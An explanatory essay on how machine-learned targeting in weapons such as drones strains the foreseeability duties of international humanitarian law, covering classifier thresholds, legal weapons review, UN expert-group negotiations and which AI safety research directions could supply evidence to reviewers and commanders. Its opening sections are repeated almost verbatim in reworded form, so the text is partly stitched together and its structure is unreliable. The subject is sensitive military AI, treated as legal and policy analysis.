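# Which AI safety research directions would make weapons legally predictable

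## Learned weapons and the people who must predict them

A learned weapon is a weapon system in which a machine-learned component helps to identify, select or engage targets. Engineers fit this component's software to examples instead of writing it rule by rule. International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict, including the choice of weapons and targets, and puts duties on the people who field and use any weapon. They can meet those duties only if the weapon's effects are foreseeable, meaning that a responsible person can anticipate them, in stated conditions of use, well enough to apply the law.

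Weapons that use machine learning are harder to predict than older weapons. AI safety researchers study why such software behaves in ways its makers did not intend, and several lines of their work might help. Some of this research could help a lawyer or an officer answer a legal question, but some would only make the weapon hit the right target more often, which armies want anyway.

### From sensor to engagement

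The learned component usually sits between a sensor and whatever steers or fires the weapon. On a drone with a thermal camera, for example, each frame is a grid of brightness values. Software picks out the regions that may contain an object, and for each region a model computes a score for every class on a fixed list, such as tank, truck and car. The scores for one object add up to one. Suppose a warm shape on a road gets 0.92 for tank, 0.05 for truck and 0.03 for car. If the developer or the user has set the threshold for tank at 0.90 beforehand, any object that scores 0.90 or more counts as a target. Depending on the design, the drone may then draw a box on a screen and wait for a human to approve, or it may fly into the object with no further human input.

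A weapon's target profile is the set of sensed features that trigger an engagement. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL, has long argued for new rules on autonomous weapons. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives examples of such features, including the shape of a type of military vehicle, its infrared or radar signature, and its speed and direction. Engineers write down the target profile of an older weapon, but most of a learned weapon's profile is in the model's fitted parameters.

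Choosing the threshold involves a tradeoff, because no setting eliminates both missed tanks and attacks on cars unless the model separates the two classes perfectly. At 0.70 the drone would engage more tanks, but also more cars that score like tanks. At 0.99 it would spare more cars and miss more tanks.

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) gives two reasons why a score of 0.92 should generally not be read as a 92% chance that the object is a tank. First, training pushes a model towards correct answers rather than accurate probabilities, so there is no particular reason to think that outputs scored 99.9% are right more often than outputs scored 95%. Second, the model can only divide its scores among the classes it has. In the paper's example, a model that reads handwritten zip codes is shown a squashed bug, and its scores for the ten digits still add up to one. Similarly,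 a drone whose only classes are tank, truck and car would divide its scores among those three when shown a tractor.

### Training, and why the code tells a reviewer so little

To train the model, developers collect images and have people label them. They start with roughly random values for the model's parameters, the numbers that link input to output. For each labelled image they compute a penalty, commonly the negative natural logarithm of the score that the model gave to the correct label. The penalty is about 0.11 if that score was 0.9 and 2.3 if it was 0.1. An algorithm then repeatedly shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the average penalty. The model learns to identify a tank from the labelled examples, without anyone writing a definition of one, which is why the ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* describes the training data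 as ultimately defining how such a system functions.

Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reported that the company Enabled Intelligence was to train targeting models for drones on 500,000 hours of footage from the war. One person would need 57 years to watch it all, day and night. A reviewer trying to learn the target profile by looking at the data would therefore see a sample at best.

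Reading the software is no easier. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) compares three kinds of system. A simplified aircraft autopilot is a list of rules (if the nose drops, lift it), so after an incident an investigator can find the rule it applied. A linear model that predicts salary from age and years of schooling has one parameter for each, so anyone can see how much each affects the prediction. A deep neural network, the usual choice for images, has millions or billions of parameters, and each affects the output only through its connections with many others. Rudner and Toner object to calling such a network a "black box", and I think they are right on the facts, because anyone with the file can inspect every parameter and researchers understand the arithmetic.

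## Learned weapons and the people who must predict them

A learned weapon is a weapon system in which a machine-learned component, meaning software that engineers fitted to examples instead of writing rule by rule, helps to identify, select or engage targets. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, including the choice of weapons and targets, puts duties on the people who field and use any weapon. They can meet those duties only if the weapon's effects are foreseeable, meaning that a responsible person can anticipate them, in stated conditions of use, well enough to apply the law.

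Machine learning makes a weapon's behavior harder to predict than it was with older weapons. AI safety researchers study why such software behaves in ways its makers did not intend, and some of their work could help a lawyer or an officer answer a legal question. Other work would only make the weapon hit the right target more often, which armies want anyway.

### From sensor to engagement

The learned component usually sits between a sensor and whatever steers or fires the weapon. In a drone with a thermal camera, for example, each frame is a grid of brightness values. Software picks out the regions that may contain an object, and for each region a model computes a score for every class on a fixed list, say tank, truck and car. The scores for one object add up to one. Suppose a warm shape on a road gets 0.92 for tank, 0.05 for truck and 0.03 for car. The object counts as a target only if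 its tank score reaches a threshold, here 0.90, that the developer or the user chose beforehand. Depending on the design, the drone may then draw a box on a screen and wait for a human to approve, or it may fly into the object with no further human input.

A weapon's target profile is the set of sensed features that it treats as marking a target and that trigger an engagement. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives as examples the shape of a type of military vehicle, its infrared or radar signature, and its speed and direction. (The ICRC is a humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL and wants new binding rules on autonomous weapons.) Engineers write down the target profile for an older weapon, but most of a learned weapon's profile lies in the model's fitted numbers.

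Choosing the threshold means trading missed tanks against cars engaged by mistake. At 0.70 the drone would engage more tanks, but also more of the cars that score like tanks. At 0.99 it would engage fewer of both. Unless the model separates the two classes perfectly, no threshold eliminates both kinds of error.

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) gives two reasons why a score of 0.92 for "tank" generally shouldn't be read as a 92% chance that the object is a tank. First, training pushes a model towards correct answers rather than accurate probabilities, so there is no particular reason to expect outputs scored 99.9% to be right more often than outputs scored 95%. Second, the model can only divide its scores among the classes it has. The paper's example is a model that reads handwritten zip codes and meets a squashed bug on the page. Its scores for the ten digits still have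 to add up to one. Similarly, a drone whose only classes are tank, truck and car has to divide its scores among those three when it sees a tractor.

### Training, and why the code tells a reviewer so little

To train the model, developers collect images and have people label them. They set the model's parameters, the numbers that link input to output, to more or less random values. For each labelled image they compute a penalty, commonly the negative natural logarithm of the score the model gave the correct label. A score of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.11, and a score of 0.1 gives a penalty of about 2.3. An algorithm then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the average penalty, and repeats this many times. The model learns to recognise a tank from the labelled examples rather than from a definition someone wrote, which is why the ICRC's *Artificial intelligence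 and machine learning in armed conflict* describes the data as ultimately defining how such a system functions.

Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reported that the company Enabled Intelligence was to train AI models for drones on 500,000 hours of footage from the war. One person watching day and night would need 57 years to watch it all, so a reviewer who hopes to learn the target profile from the data will see a sample at best.

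It is also hard to predict what a learned weapon will do by reading its software. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) contrasts deep neural networks with systems that people can follow. A simplified aircraft autopilot is a list of rules (if the nose drops, lift it), so an investigator can work out afterwards which rule it applied. A linear model that predicts salary from age and years of schooling has one parameter for each, so anyone can see how much each counts. A deep neural network, the usual choice for images, has millions or even billions of parameters, and each affects the output only in combination with many others. Anyone with the file can inspect every number, and researchers understand the arithmetic, so Rudner and Toner note that "black box" is not quite the right name. But nobody can get from those numbers to a statement such as "it fires at things with turrets".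 The model may be relying on something else, like the image classifier in one of their examples, which identifies a sailboat partly by the ocean around it.

The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition dating from the late 1980s, follows a rule that can be stated in one sentence. It circles over an area until its receiver picks up a radar signal of a listed kind, then flies to the source and crashes into it. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) uses the Harpy as its example of an autonomous weapon that behaves predictably. Its user still may not know which radar it will strike, or when, and it would attack a military radar next to a hospital as readily as one in a desert. But a lawyer who has read the rule can identify that problem without testing the weapon, and can ask which civilian radars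 transmit in the same way. A classifier trained on pictures of vehicles has no such rule to read. Someone has to find out by experiment what triggers it, and the answer may change with the surroundings. The paper gives the scenario of a targeting model, trained in forests, that misidentifies vehicles in a desert.

Autonomy and machine learning are separate properties of a weapon. The ICRC notes that air-defence systems can select and engage targets by themselves, yet generally run on simple, rule-based software. A weapon can also have a machine-learned component when a human picks every target.

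### Where learned weapons are in use

Both sides in the war in Ukraine use learned weapons. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (late October 2026) describes the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a small attack drone that dozens of Ukrainian units fly. Its maker, The Fourth Law, trains a neural network on combat footage to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects. In a test outside Kyiv, a pilot selected a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road, waited for the drone to lock on, and let go of the stick. The drone then flew itself to the car. In combat, the onboard computer takes over for the last 500 metres.

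The company's head of testing told NPR that humans select the target. If so, the drone would not be an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, because locking on to a target that a human has already chosen doesn't count as selecting one. It is still a learned weapon, because a trained model has to keep tracking the right car. The difference between the two categories may be small, since the company's founder told NPR that this kind of software can also choose a target autonomously.

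It is hard to say how many weapons already do so in combat. Activists say that drones able to strike independently have been used in some select instances but not rolled out widely, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The ICRC says militaries use autonomous weapons of all kinds, learned or not, much more narrowly than the technology allows. They mostly aim them at missiles, radars and warships, keep them to places without civilians, and have a human watching who can intervene. These limits make prediction easier, but a vehicle classifier used over a road with civilian traffic operates without them.

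### Three rules on attacks

IHL has many rules, but three of them govern nearly every decision to attack.

Distinction means that attackers may direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Some objects, such as tanks, are military by nature. Others become military through their purpose or use. A farm truck, for example, becomes a military objective when someone loads it with shells, even though it looks the same as before. The ICRC considers generalised target profiles ill-suited to this second kind of object, because its status depends on context that a sensor may not detect.

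If the target is lawful, proportionality still forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. A classifier score does not directly measure either the harm or the advantage. For example, a score of 0.99 for "tank" does not indicate who lives in the house behind the tank or how much the tank matters to the battle.

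Precautions are the steps that attackers must take, as far as feasible, to spare civilians: verifying the target, choosing the weapon and time that will do less civilian harm, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm excessive.

Organisations with very different views of military AI agree that humans must judge proportionality. The NSCAI, the US government's National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, held that designers can and should build autonomous weapons to carry out human directions about proportionality, but that the moral reasoning remains a human commander's responsibility. The ICRC likewise holds that all three rules require human judgement in context. On either view, someone must know enough about the weapon to make that judgement.

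### Who has to predict, and what they know

Developers are the first who must predict how a learned weapon will behave, often years before any attack. They know what went into the training data, who labelled it, and what they trained the algorithm to optimise, but they seldom know where an army will use the weapon.

Testers run the finished system and count its errors, and what they find can be passed on to the soldiers who use it. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* gives an example. If tests reveal that a camera may mistake trees for civilians, soldiers can look out for that error. But if an infrared sensor reads a cluster of hot radiators as people, and no test included radiators, soldiers have no reason to suspect a problem until after the shooting. Cummings (2026), drawing on the record of self-driving cars, argues that only real-world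 tests reveal such hidden failures and that relying on simulation alone could be catastrophic. Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), goes further and calls the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". "Unforeseeable" fits the radiator error but is too strong for the tree error, which tests can reveal.

A legal review is a state's assessment of whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the treaty's parties to make this assessment. The reviewer works from what developers and testers provide, and must consider the weapon's expected uses in general, before anyone has a particular attack in mind.

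The commander has a particular attack in mind and knows details that no one could have known earlier, such as the road, the hour and the market that opens on Thursdays. The commander's knowledge of the model comes from the manual, the training course and any limits the reviewer attached.

The operator sees the live picture but has very little time to act on it. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the Lupynis's last 500 metres in 18 seconds. In that time the operator has to notice that something is wrong and, if the design and the radio link allow it, stop the attack.

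No one person has both the details of the model and the facts of the attack at any stage, so much depends on what each person passes to the next. Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, recommend that states assess risks throughout a system's life, from design through testing and deployment to updates and retirement. This matters for a learned weapon because developers who retrain the model on recent footage may change the target profile, in which case the reviewer's test report no longer describes the current weapon.

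### The research directions

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET) contrasts machine learning with the engineering behind aircraft and cars, where control theory lets designers validate a system and guarantee an extremely low chance of failure. Modern machine learning has no such guarantees. Each research direction below provides a different partial substitute.

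| Direction | What it is | The question behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Stating, in data, objectives or rules, what the system should do | What should count as a target? |
| Testing | Running the system in chosen conditions and measuring its errors | How often does it go wrong in conditions like these? |
| Robustness | Keeping the system within safe limits in unfamiliar conditions or when an enemy tries to deceive it | Will it behave the same way somewhere else? |
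| Uncertainty estimation | Methods by which a model reports how likely its own output is to be wrong | When should the weapon hold fire? |
| Formal verification | Mathematical proof that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated set | What can the system never do? |
| Runtime monitoring | Checks during operation that restrict, replace or stop the learned component | What limits the damage if the model is wrong? |
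| Interpretability | Research into how a model's internal workings produce its outputs | Why did the model give this object that score? |

A research direction matters legally if its output helps a reviewer or commander apply the rules on attacks. Research can improve a weapon without doing this. Suppose retraining cuts a classifier's error rate on a test set from 5% to 2%. The weapon will hit fewer wrong objects if the battlefield resembles the test set, but a commander who wants to send it over a road with farm traffic still needs to know whether tractors are among the remaining errors. A test showing that the model mistakes tractors for armoured vehicles at dusk would leave the error rate unchanged, but the commander would know not to launch at dusk.

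## What the law requires someone to foresee

Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains most of the modern rules on attacks, has no article on predictability, but people can obey several of its rules only if they know in advance roughly what a weapon will do. The clearest example is the proportionality rule, which depends on the civilian harm that "may be expected" from an attack. A commander who has no idea how a weapon behaves can't judge what harm to expect.

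When the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić in 2003 over the siege of Sarajevo, the judges asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected, making reasonable use of the information available. This standard does not require certainty, and what is foreseeable under it depends partly on what information reaches the attacker. Suppose a developer discovers that a model confuses ambulances with armoured vehicles in snow. A court can expect the commander to have taken this finding into account if it is in the manual, but the commander may have a good excuse if the developer never shared it.

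Armies have long supplied this kind of information about older weapons. Artillery firing tables, for example, give the scatter of shells at each range, so an officer can estimate how many shells aimed at a crossroads are likely to land on the houses beside it. Nobody can compile such a simple table for a weapon that uses machine learning, because its errors depend on what its sensor detects as well as on how far it flies.

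### Five questions

Five questions cover the rules on attacks that depend on foresight.

| | Question | Articles of Protocol I | Who has to answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Can the user direct the weapon at a specific military objective? | 51(4)(b) | Reviewer, then commander |
| Limits | Can the user limit its effects as the Protocol requires? | 51(4)(c) | Reviewer, then commander |
| Expected harm | What civilian harm is likely from this attack? | 51(5)(b), 57(2)(a) | Commander |
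| Doubt | What happens when a target's status is unclear? | 50(1), 52(3) | Commander, and whoever sets the weapon's thresholds |
| Cancellation | Can someone stop the attack when the facts change? | 57(2)(b) | Commander and operator |

**Aim.** The V-2 rocket is a standard example of a weapon that can't be aimed precisely enough, because Germany could aim it at London but not at a particular factory there. An autonomous weapon that uses a learned model may be far more accurate and still raise a question about aim, because its user chooses an area and a target profile, and the weapon looks for objects that match. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2023) reported a disagreement over whether a class of targets can count as a "specific military objective". If "tanks in this valley" is specific enough, a reviewer needs evidence of how well the model distinguishes tanks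 from everything else there. If it isn't, the reviewer also needs evidence that the weapon will go to one particular tank, which a good classifier does not provide.

The usual example of a weapon whose effects can't be limited is a germ that spreads from soldiers to everyone else. A munition that recognises tanks perfectly can have the same problem, for instance if it flies on into the next valley when it finds none in the first, or keeps searching after a ceasefire. Engineers can often limit the area, duration and number of strikes with ordinary code. Limiting the kinds of object it strikes is harder, because that depends on what the weapon's model learned.

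The commander has to estimate the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian property, and weigh them against the "concrete and direct military advantage" of the attack. The estimate must include people near a real tank and people in a car that the weapon misidentifies as a tank. Article 57(2)(a) also requires the commander to choose the less harmful weapon, so a commander choosing between a munition that uses machine learning to identify targets and a missile that a crew guides by camera needs error figures for both, measured in similar conditions.

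The same article contains the duty to verify targets. *Target Selection by Machines*, published by the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war institute at West Point, argues that this duty concerns the actual object under attack, not its category. Even if everyone agrees that mobile rocket launchers are military, the object on the sensor may be a launcher or a civilian van. Sari (2026) concludes that nobody can finish verifying a target when they switch on an autonomous weapon, because the weapon hasn't found its target yet. Sari splits the duty into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding what the object is in law, and linking all of this to one individual object. The machine then performs some of these steps, and the commander has to know how well it performs them.

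If verification leaves doubt about whether a person is a civilian, Article 50(1) of the Protocol requires attackers to treat that person as one. Article 52(3) requires them, when in doubt, to presume that objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools, are not in military use. Neither article specifies how much doubt triggers the presumption. On ratifying the Protocol, the United Kingdom declared that the rule on persons applies only where substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information. A classifier's score doesn't measure this kind of doubt. A classifier can assign a high probability to a building being a school without any information about whether a mortar crew is inside.

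**Cancellation.** Attackers must call off or suspend an attack if "it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive, which means it must become apparent to someone. If a munition searches for an hour without a radio link and a column of refugees enters the area after ten minutes, the operator may learn of them but be unable to stop the attack. If the munition has a link but sends back no useful picture, the operator could stop the attack but wouldn't know there was a reason to. The commander needs to foresee both problems before launch, because afterwards it is too late to choose another weapon.

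### Legal review, and who must carry it out

Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Besides the five questions, the reviewer checks whether a treaty bans the weapon outright and whether it is of a nature to cause unnecessary suffering. But the five questions account for most of the difficulty in reviewing a weapon that uses machine learning.

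The phrase "some or all" covers both partial and total prohibitions. If nobody could ever direct the weapon at a military objective, the state must not use it at all. More likely, the reviewer will find the weapon acceptable in some places but not in others, and can then attach conditions, such as use only in open desert or no use within a given distance of a town. Those conditions become instructions to the commander.

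Reviewers can most fully assess aim and limits, which concern what a weapon can do. They cannot estimate the harm from an attack that nobody has planned yet, but they can check that a commander will have the error figures to estimate it, that the weapon has a defined response to unclear objects, and that an operator will have the time and means to stop the weapon. A favourable review is necessary but not enough, because the last three questions come up again with every attack. Article 36 leaves the method of review to each state and does not require publication, so outsiders seldom learn what evidence a reviewer had.

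This treaty duty binds only parties to the Protocol, which do not include the United States, Israel, India or Türkiye. The US Defense Department does, however, require legal reviews under its own directives. Many lawyers hold that the core rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions bind every state as customary law, but fewer hold that Article 36 does.

The disagreement came up in September 2026 at the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), where states discuss lethal autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The meeting's transcripts come from automatic speech recognition and are not official records. In one of them, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ukraine's delegate observed that some states outside the Protocol have effective review procedures while some parties have none. Membership of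 the Protocol is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone has examined a given weapon. In another UN transcript, from the last day, Türkiye said for the record that it would carry out reviews only in accordance with its own obligations, and that accepting the text did not mean accepting its rules as settled customary law.

It is also unclear how much of a system a reviewer must examine, a question Aurel Sari takes up in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The GGE's final report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together", whereas earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated. In a network, one drone may spot an object, a computer elsewhere may classify it and a third machine may strike it, and the members of the chain can change from hour to hour. Sari points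 out that the combination may then be impossible to determine in advance, and that assets which are not weapons might need an Article 36 review because they can feed data into a weapon. This is a serious problem for prediction, because a reviewer who tests the model with one camera learns little about how it will behave when a different aircraft supplies the image.

### Why the law sets no error rate

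The law sets no permitted error rate, and a hypothetical example shows why a single figure would not work.

Suppose a munition detects 95% of the tanks it passes over and mistakes 0.1% of civilian vehicles for tanks. A commander considers using it in two places, one with 20 tanks and 500 civilian vehicles and the other with 5 tanks and 2,000 civilian vehicles.

| | First place | Second place |
|---|---|---|
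| Tanks | 20 | 5 |
| Civilian vehicles | 500 | 2,000 |
| Right detections, on average | 19 | 4.75 |
| Wrong detections, on average | 0.5 | 2 |
| Share of detections that are wrong | 2.6% | 30% |
| Chance of at least one wrong detection | 39% | 86% |

The classifier is the same in both columns, so the share of wrong detections depends only on the number of civilian vehicles per tank. For *T* tanks and *C* civilian vehicles, that share is 0.001*C* / (0.001*C* + 0.95*T*). The first location has 25 civilian vehicles per tank and the second has 400. If the munitions strike everything they classify as a tank, the second attack will hit sixteen times as many civilian vehicles per tank destroyed. If the tanks have left before the munitions arrive, every detection is wrong.

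(The last row of the table assumes that the errors are independent of one another, which is generous. If the model's weakness is one type of lorry, a convoy of those lorries could produce ten errors at once and a month without them could produce none.)

A legal ceiling of 0.1% on the share of civilian vehicles mistaken for targets would therefore permit both attacks. A ceiling on the share of wrong detections would distinguish between them, but it would not account for the military advantage, which the law requires the commander to weigh. The five tanks might be about to shell a town, and the twenty might be awaiting repair. Nor would the ceiling account for feasible alternatives. A 2.6% share may be hard to defend if the unit has a better weapon available, or could wait until night when the road is empty.

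Some weapons law does set numerical failure rates. The CCW's 1996 amended protocol on mines requires that no more than 10% of remotely delivered anti-personnel mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and that no more than one in a thousand still work as mines after 120 days. A fixed limit is workable for mines because a self-destruct timer fails at much the same rate whoever is nearby, but the share of a classifier's detections that are wrong changes with the mix of people and vehicles it observes.

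A state could still set its own limit. If it decided that at most 5% of this munition's detections could be wrong, its reviewer could work backwards and restrict use to places with no more than 50 civilian vehicles for each tank. A commander could apply that rule with a traffic estimate and some intelligence about the enemy. But the rule is only as reliable as the 95% and 0.1% rates, which testers measured in particular conditions. Foreseeing the harm therefore requires both the reviewer, who has to supply the two rates and say where they hold, and the commander, who has to supply the counts.

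### What states tried to write down

The GGE worked for three years on "elements of an instrument" for lethal autonomous weapons, in effect building blocks for a possible treaty. These weapons only partly overlap with learned weapons, but the group's drafts are the closest states have come to a common text on foreseeability.

The *Rolling text* (18 December 2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems records provisional agreement. It would prohibit using such a weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited", as IHL requires in the circumstances of use. Article 51(4)(c) of the Protocol already covers effects that nobody can limit, and the draft adds effects that nobody can anticipate. Another provision says that "those responsible for their use" must anticipate the effects, and suggests making this easier by restricting the types of target, the duration, the area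 and the number of engagements.

In July 2026 the Chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a draft final report. According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the draft kept the prohibition and paired it with a clause on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The ICRC wanted to keep both, which in its view gave practical form to the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

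Delegates objected to the four terms in September. The first dispute was over degree. Australia, France and Singapore wanted "adequately" or "sufficiently" put back in the clause, and Australia's delegate argued, reasonably, that the system has to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. According to the same United Nations transcript, the British delegate also wanted "sufficiently", but added that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning, though all are in wide technical use. She took "traceable" to be about reconstructing a system's data and decision logic, not finding a person to hold accountable, and thought "explainable" could cover both terms.

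The Chair's revised draft of 3 September kept "traceable" and dropped "explainable", to the regret of Chile, Peru, Austria and others. It also restored "adequately", but only before "reliable". In that day's debate, which the United Nations also transcribed automatically, Türkiye objected that the text could now be read as a guarantee of absolute predictability, which no complex system can offer, human operators included. Pakistan replied that it wasn't asking for absolute predictability, but that nobody can anticipate the effects of a system whose behaviour is unpredictable. Switzerland asked how a state could comply with IHL, for instance in assessing collateral damage, without predicting the effects of its weapons.

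Israel and the United States wanted the clause deleted. Israel objected that the terms set no clear standard and had no clear relation to compliance with IHL. An academic observer from Nottingham University had tried to meet that sort of objection by proposing definitions, such as defining predictability as the ability to reliably anticipate a system's outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions of use. The definition is sensible but doesn't settle who must do the anticipating or how well. Israel's objection was harder to meet than Türkiye's, which could be met by adding an adverb. A weapon can be highly predictable and still unlawful, for example if it reliably strikes every vehicle on a road.

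The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reported that the final version contains none of the four terms, and blamed changes that Russia, the United States and others had insisted on. The word "anticipated" did remain. The Chair presented the report the following week and said its risk measures rested on a requirement that people can understand the use and "anticipated effects" of these weapons in different circumstances, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. On 3 September, the US delegation had raised technical concerns about the December prohibition on effects that "cannot be anticipated and limited". Neither the Chair nor Human Rights Watch mentioned what happened to that prohibition.

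The Chair also recorded an understanding that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If they give the weapon only a class of targets and let it select objects within that class, it still counts as autonomous. This settles what the GGE's text covers, but not whether a class can be a specific military objective under the Protocol.

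The report then went to the CCW's Review Conference in November, where more than 100 states wanted to start negotiating a binding treaty. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, says those talks broke down on 21 November over Russian objections. The convention's rules require all 128 parties to agree, and they settled on a weaker mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA attributed the weaker mandate to opposition from the United States as well as Russia.

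### A test for the research

For now, a reviewer of learned weapons has to work with existing law, and no treaty calls for an "explainable" or "predictable" weapon. Dropping those words was less of a loss than it may seem, because a developer could have tried to satisfy them with a feature, such as a heat map that highlights part of an image, whether or not it helped anyone apply a rule on attacks. On 3 September the US delegation reasonably asked for a clearer link between the proposed measures and their purpose, which it took to be compliance with IHL.

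The five questions provide that link and lead to a test. **A research direction serves the law if it gives a named person evidence that answers one of the five questions for stated conditions of use.** The person can be identified by role, such as the reviewer for a certain munition or the officer who orders its launch. That person must be able to examine the evidence or have someone else check it, so a manufacturer's assurance is not enough. The conditions must be stated because the answers for the same weapon can vary greatly with them, as the two places in the example show.

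Traditional artillery firing tables meet the law's foreseeability requirement. They list the measured scatter for a given gun, shell and range, which an officer uses to estimate expected harm.

Suppose researchers raise the hypothetical munition's detection rate from 95% to 99%. At the second location, the share of wrong detections falls only from 30% to 29%, so the commander's legal problem barely changes. A finding like the earlier one about tractors at dusk doesn't improve the weapon, but the commander can learn from it when not to launch.

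Some research does both. Halving the rate at which the system mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones would cut the share of wrong detections in the second location to about 17%, and fewer civilians would die even if nobody told the commander. That improvement has legal value, but the duty to choose the less harmful weapon falls on people, and they can act on the improvement only if someone has measured it, recorded where the measurement holds and told them.

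## How UNIDIR and CSET divide the problem

The research institutes UNIDIR and CSET each divide the problem of unpredictable machine learning into categories that only partly overlap. UNIDIR, whose research serves disarmament diplomats, starts from what people must be able to anticipate about a weapon. CSET, whose series *Key Concepts in AI Safety* explains technical research to policymakers, starts from why models fail. Neither ranks research by legal need, so a reviewer deciding what evidence to ask for has to compare their categories with the five questions.

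### Predictability and understandability

UNIDIR's main study of the subject is *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), by Arthur Holland Michel. Diplomats already considered predictability and understandability vital, but the study's press release, *Mystery Machines* (2020), noted that it was still unclear what either word means for an AI system. In a list of its publications, UNIDIR (2023) explains that people want an AI system to do what they expect (predictability) and to do it for reasons they can make sense of (understandability).

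System predictability is how far people can anticipate a system's behaviour in use from its design and testing. Understandability is how far a given person can grasp what the system does, why, and where it fails, so it varies from person to person. Either can exist without the other. An operator may know from hundreds of flights that a drone veers in fog without knowing why. The drone's developer may know exactly how its model weighs heat against shape but be unable to predict what the drone will do over a flock of sheep.

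The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* splits predictability further, into knowing the process by which a system carries out its task (the narrow sense) and knowing the outcome (the broad sense). The Harpy, with its one-sentence rule, is more predictable in the narrow sense. A learned weapon can be more predictable in the broad sense, because testers may forecast its results well in conditions they have tried without knowing how the model produces them. Legal rules mostly concern outcomes, so this could be enough for an attack in those conditions. The forecast is much weaker in new conditions, because nobody can tell which changes will affect the model's behavior.

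The ICRC also distinguishes predictability from reliability, which measures how often a system fails. Suppose a classifier fails in 50 of 1,000 test runs, or 5%. If the failures are spread evenly, a commander can expect a failure rate of about 5% in any of the tested conditions. But if 48 of them occurred in the 100 runs over snow, the failure rate is 48% over snow and about 0.2% in the other conditions. Overall reliability is the same in both cases, but in the second, a commander who knows about the snow can wait for a thaw and then use the weapon with far more confidence.

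*UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a summary of the institute's research, explains that a weapon's predictability and understandability depend on its surroundings and on the people involved. Both get harder to achieve as the system or its environment becomes more complex. Parts of a system, or several systems in a swarm, can also interact in hidden ways and create feedback loops, which may be more likely when the systems rely on machine learning. Some remedies can make the problem worse, as when engineers add redundant components to guard against a failure but make the system more complex or encourage operators to trust it too much.

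*The Black Box, Unlocked* considers what people need to know before, during and after a system's use. The five questions don't cover the last stage, because a reviewer, commander or operator has to answer them by the end of the attack. Afterwards, investigators need to know why the system behaved as it did and whether the people responsible had reasonably anticipated its effects. Their findings matter for the next attack once the manual includes them.

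The study ends with five recommendations, which the website ai-regulation.com lists in *UNIDIR New Report on the Predictability and Understandability in Military AI*:

- adopt a common taxonomy of the two concepts;
- look at civilian work on them;
- study what determines the appropriate level of each;
- develop standardised metrics to grade them;
- assess whether training and testing can give people a robust understanding of AI and prepare them for its unpredictability.

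The proposal for metrics is hard to reconcile with UNIDIR's own finding that neither quality is universally measurable. It could still work if each grade applied to stated conditions, as the figures in a firing table do. A single grade for the whole weapon would hide how it performs in particular conditions, such as snow.

### Failures that nobody can name in advance

Spazian and colleagues also describe what a legal review of an autonomous weapon would involve. The reviewer would have to anticipate how the system performs in its proposed functions and environments, and model how it could fail and what each failure would do. The reviewer would also check that the training and test environments closely match the intended ones, and judge whether the weapon's users could anticipate or respond to problems. The institute thinks existing test methods need a significant overhaul before reviewers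 can do all this. If the system keeps learning in service, the review may also need regular revision.

Failures that nobody has seen are hard to model. *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021) traces such failures to the data a system collects, since war makes it difficult for those data to be complete, accurate and similar to the data its developers used.

Spazian and colleagues describe a paradox. It may be impossible to hold an officer responsible for harm from a fault that nobody could specifically anticipate. But everyone knows that autonomous systems fail, and that may be reason enough to expect some harm, even if its form and timing are unknown.

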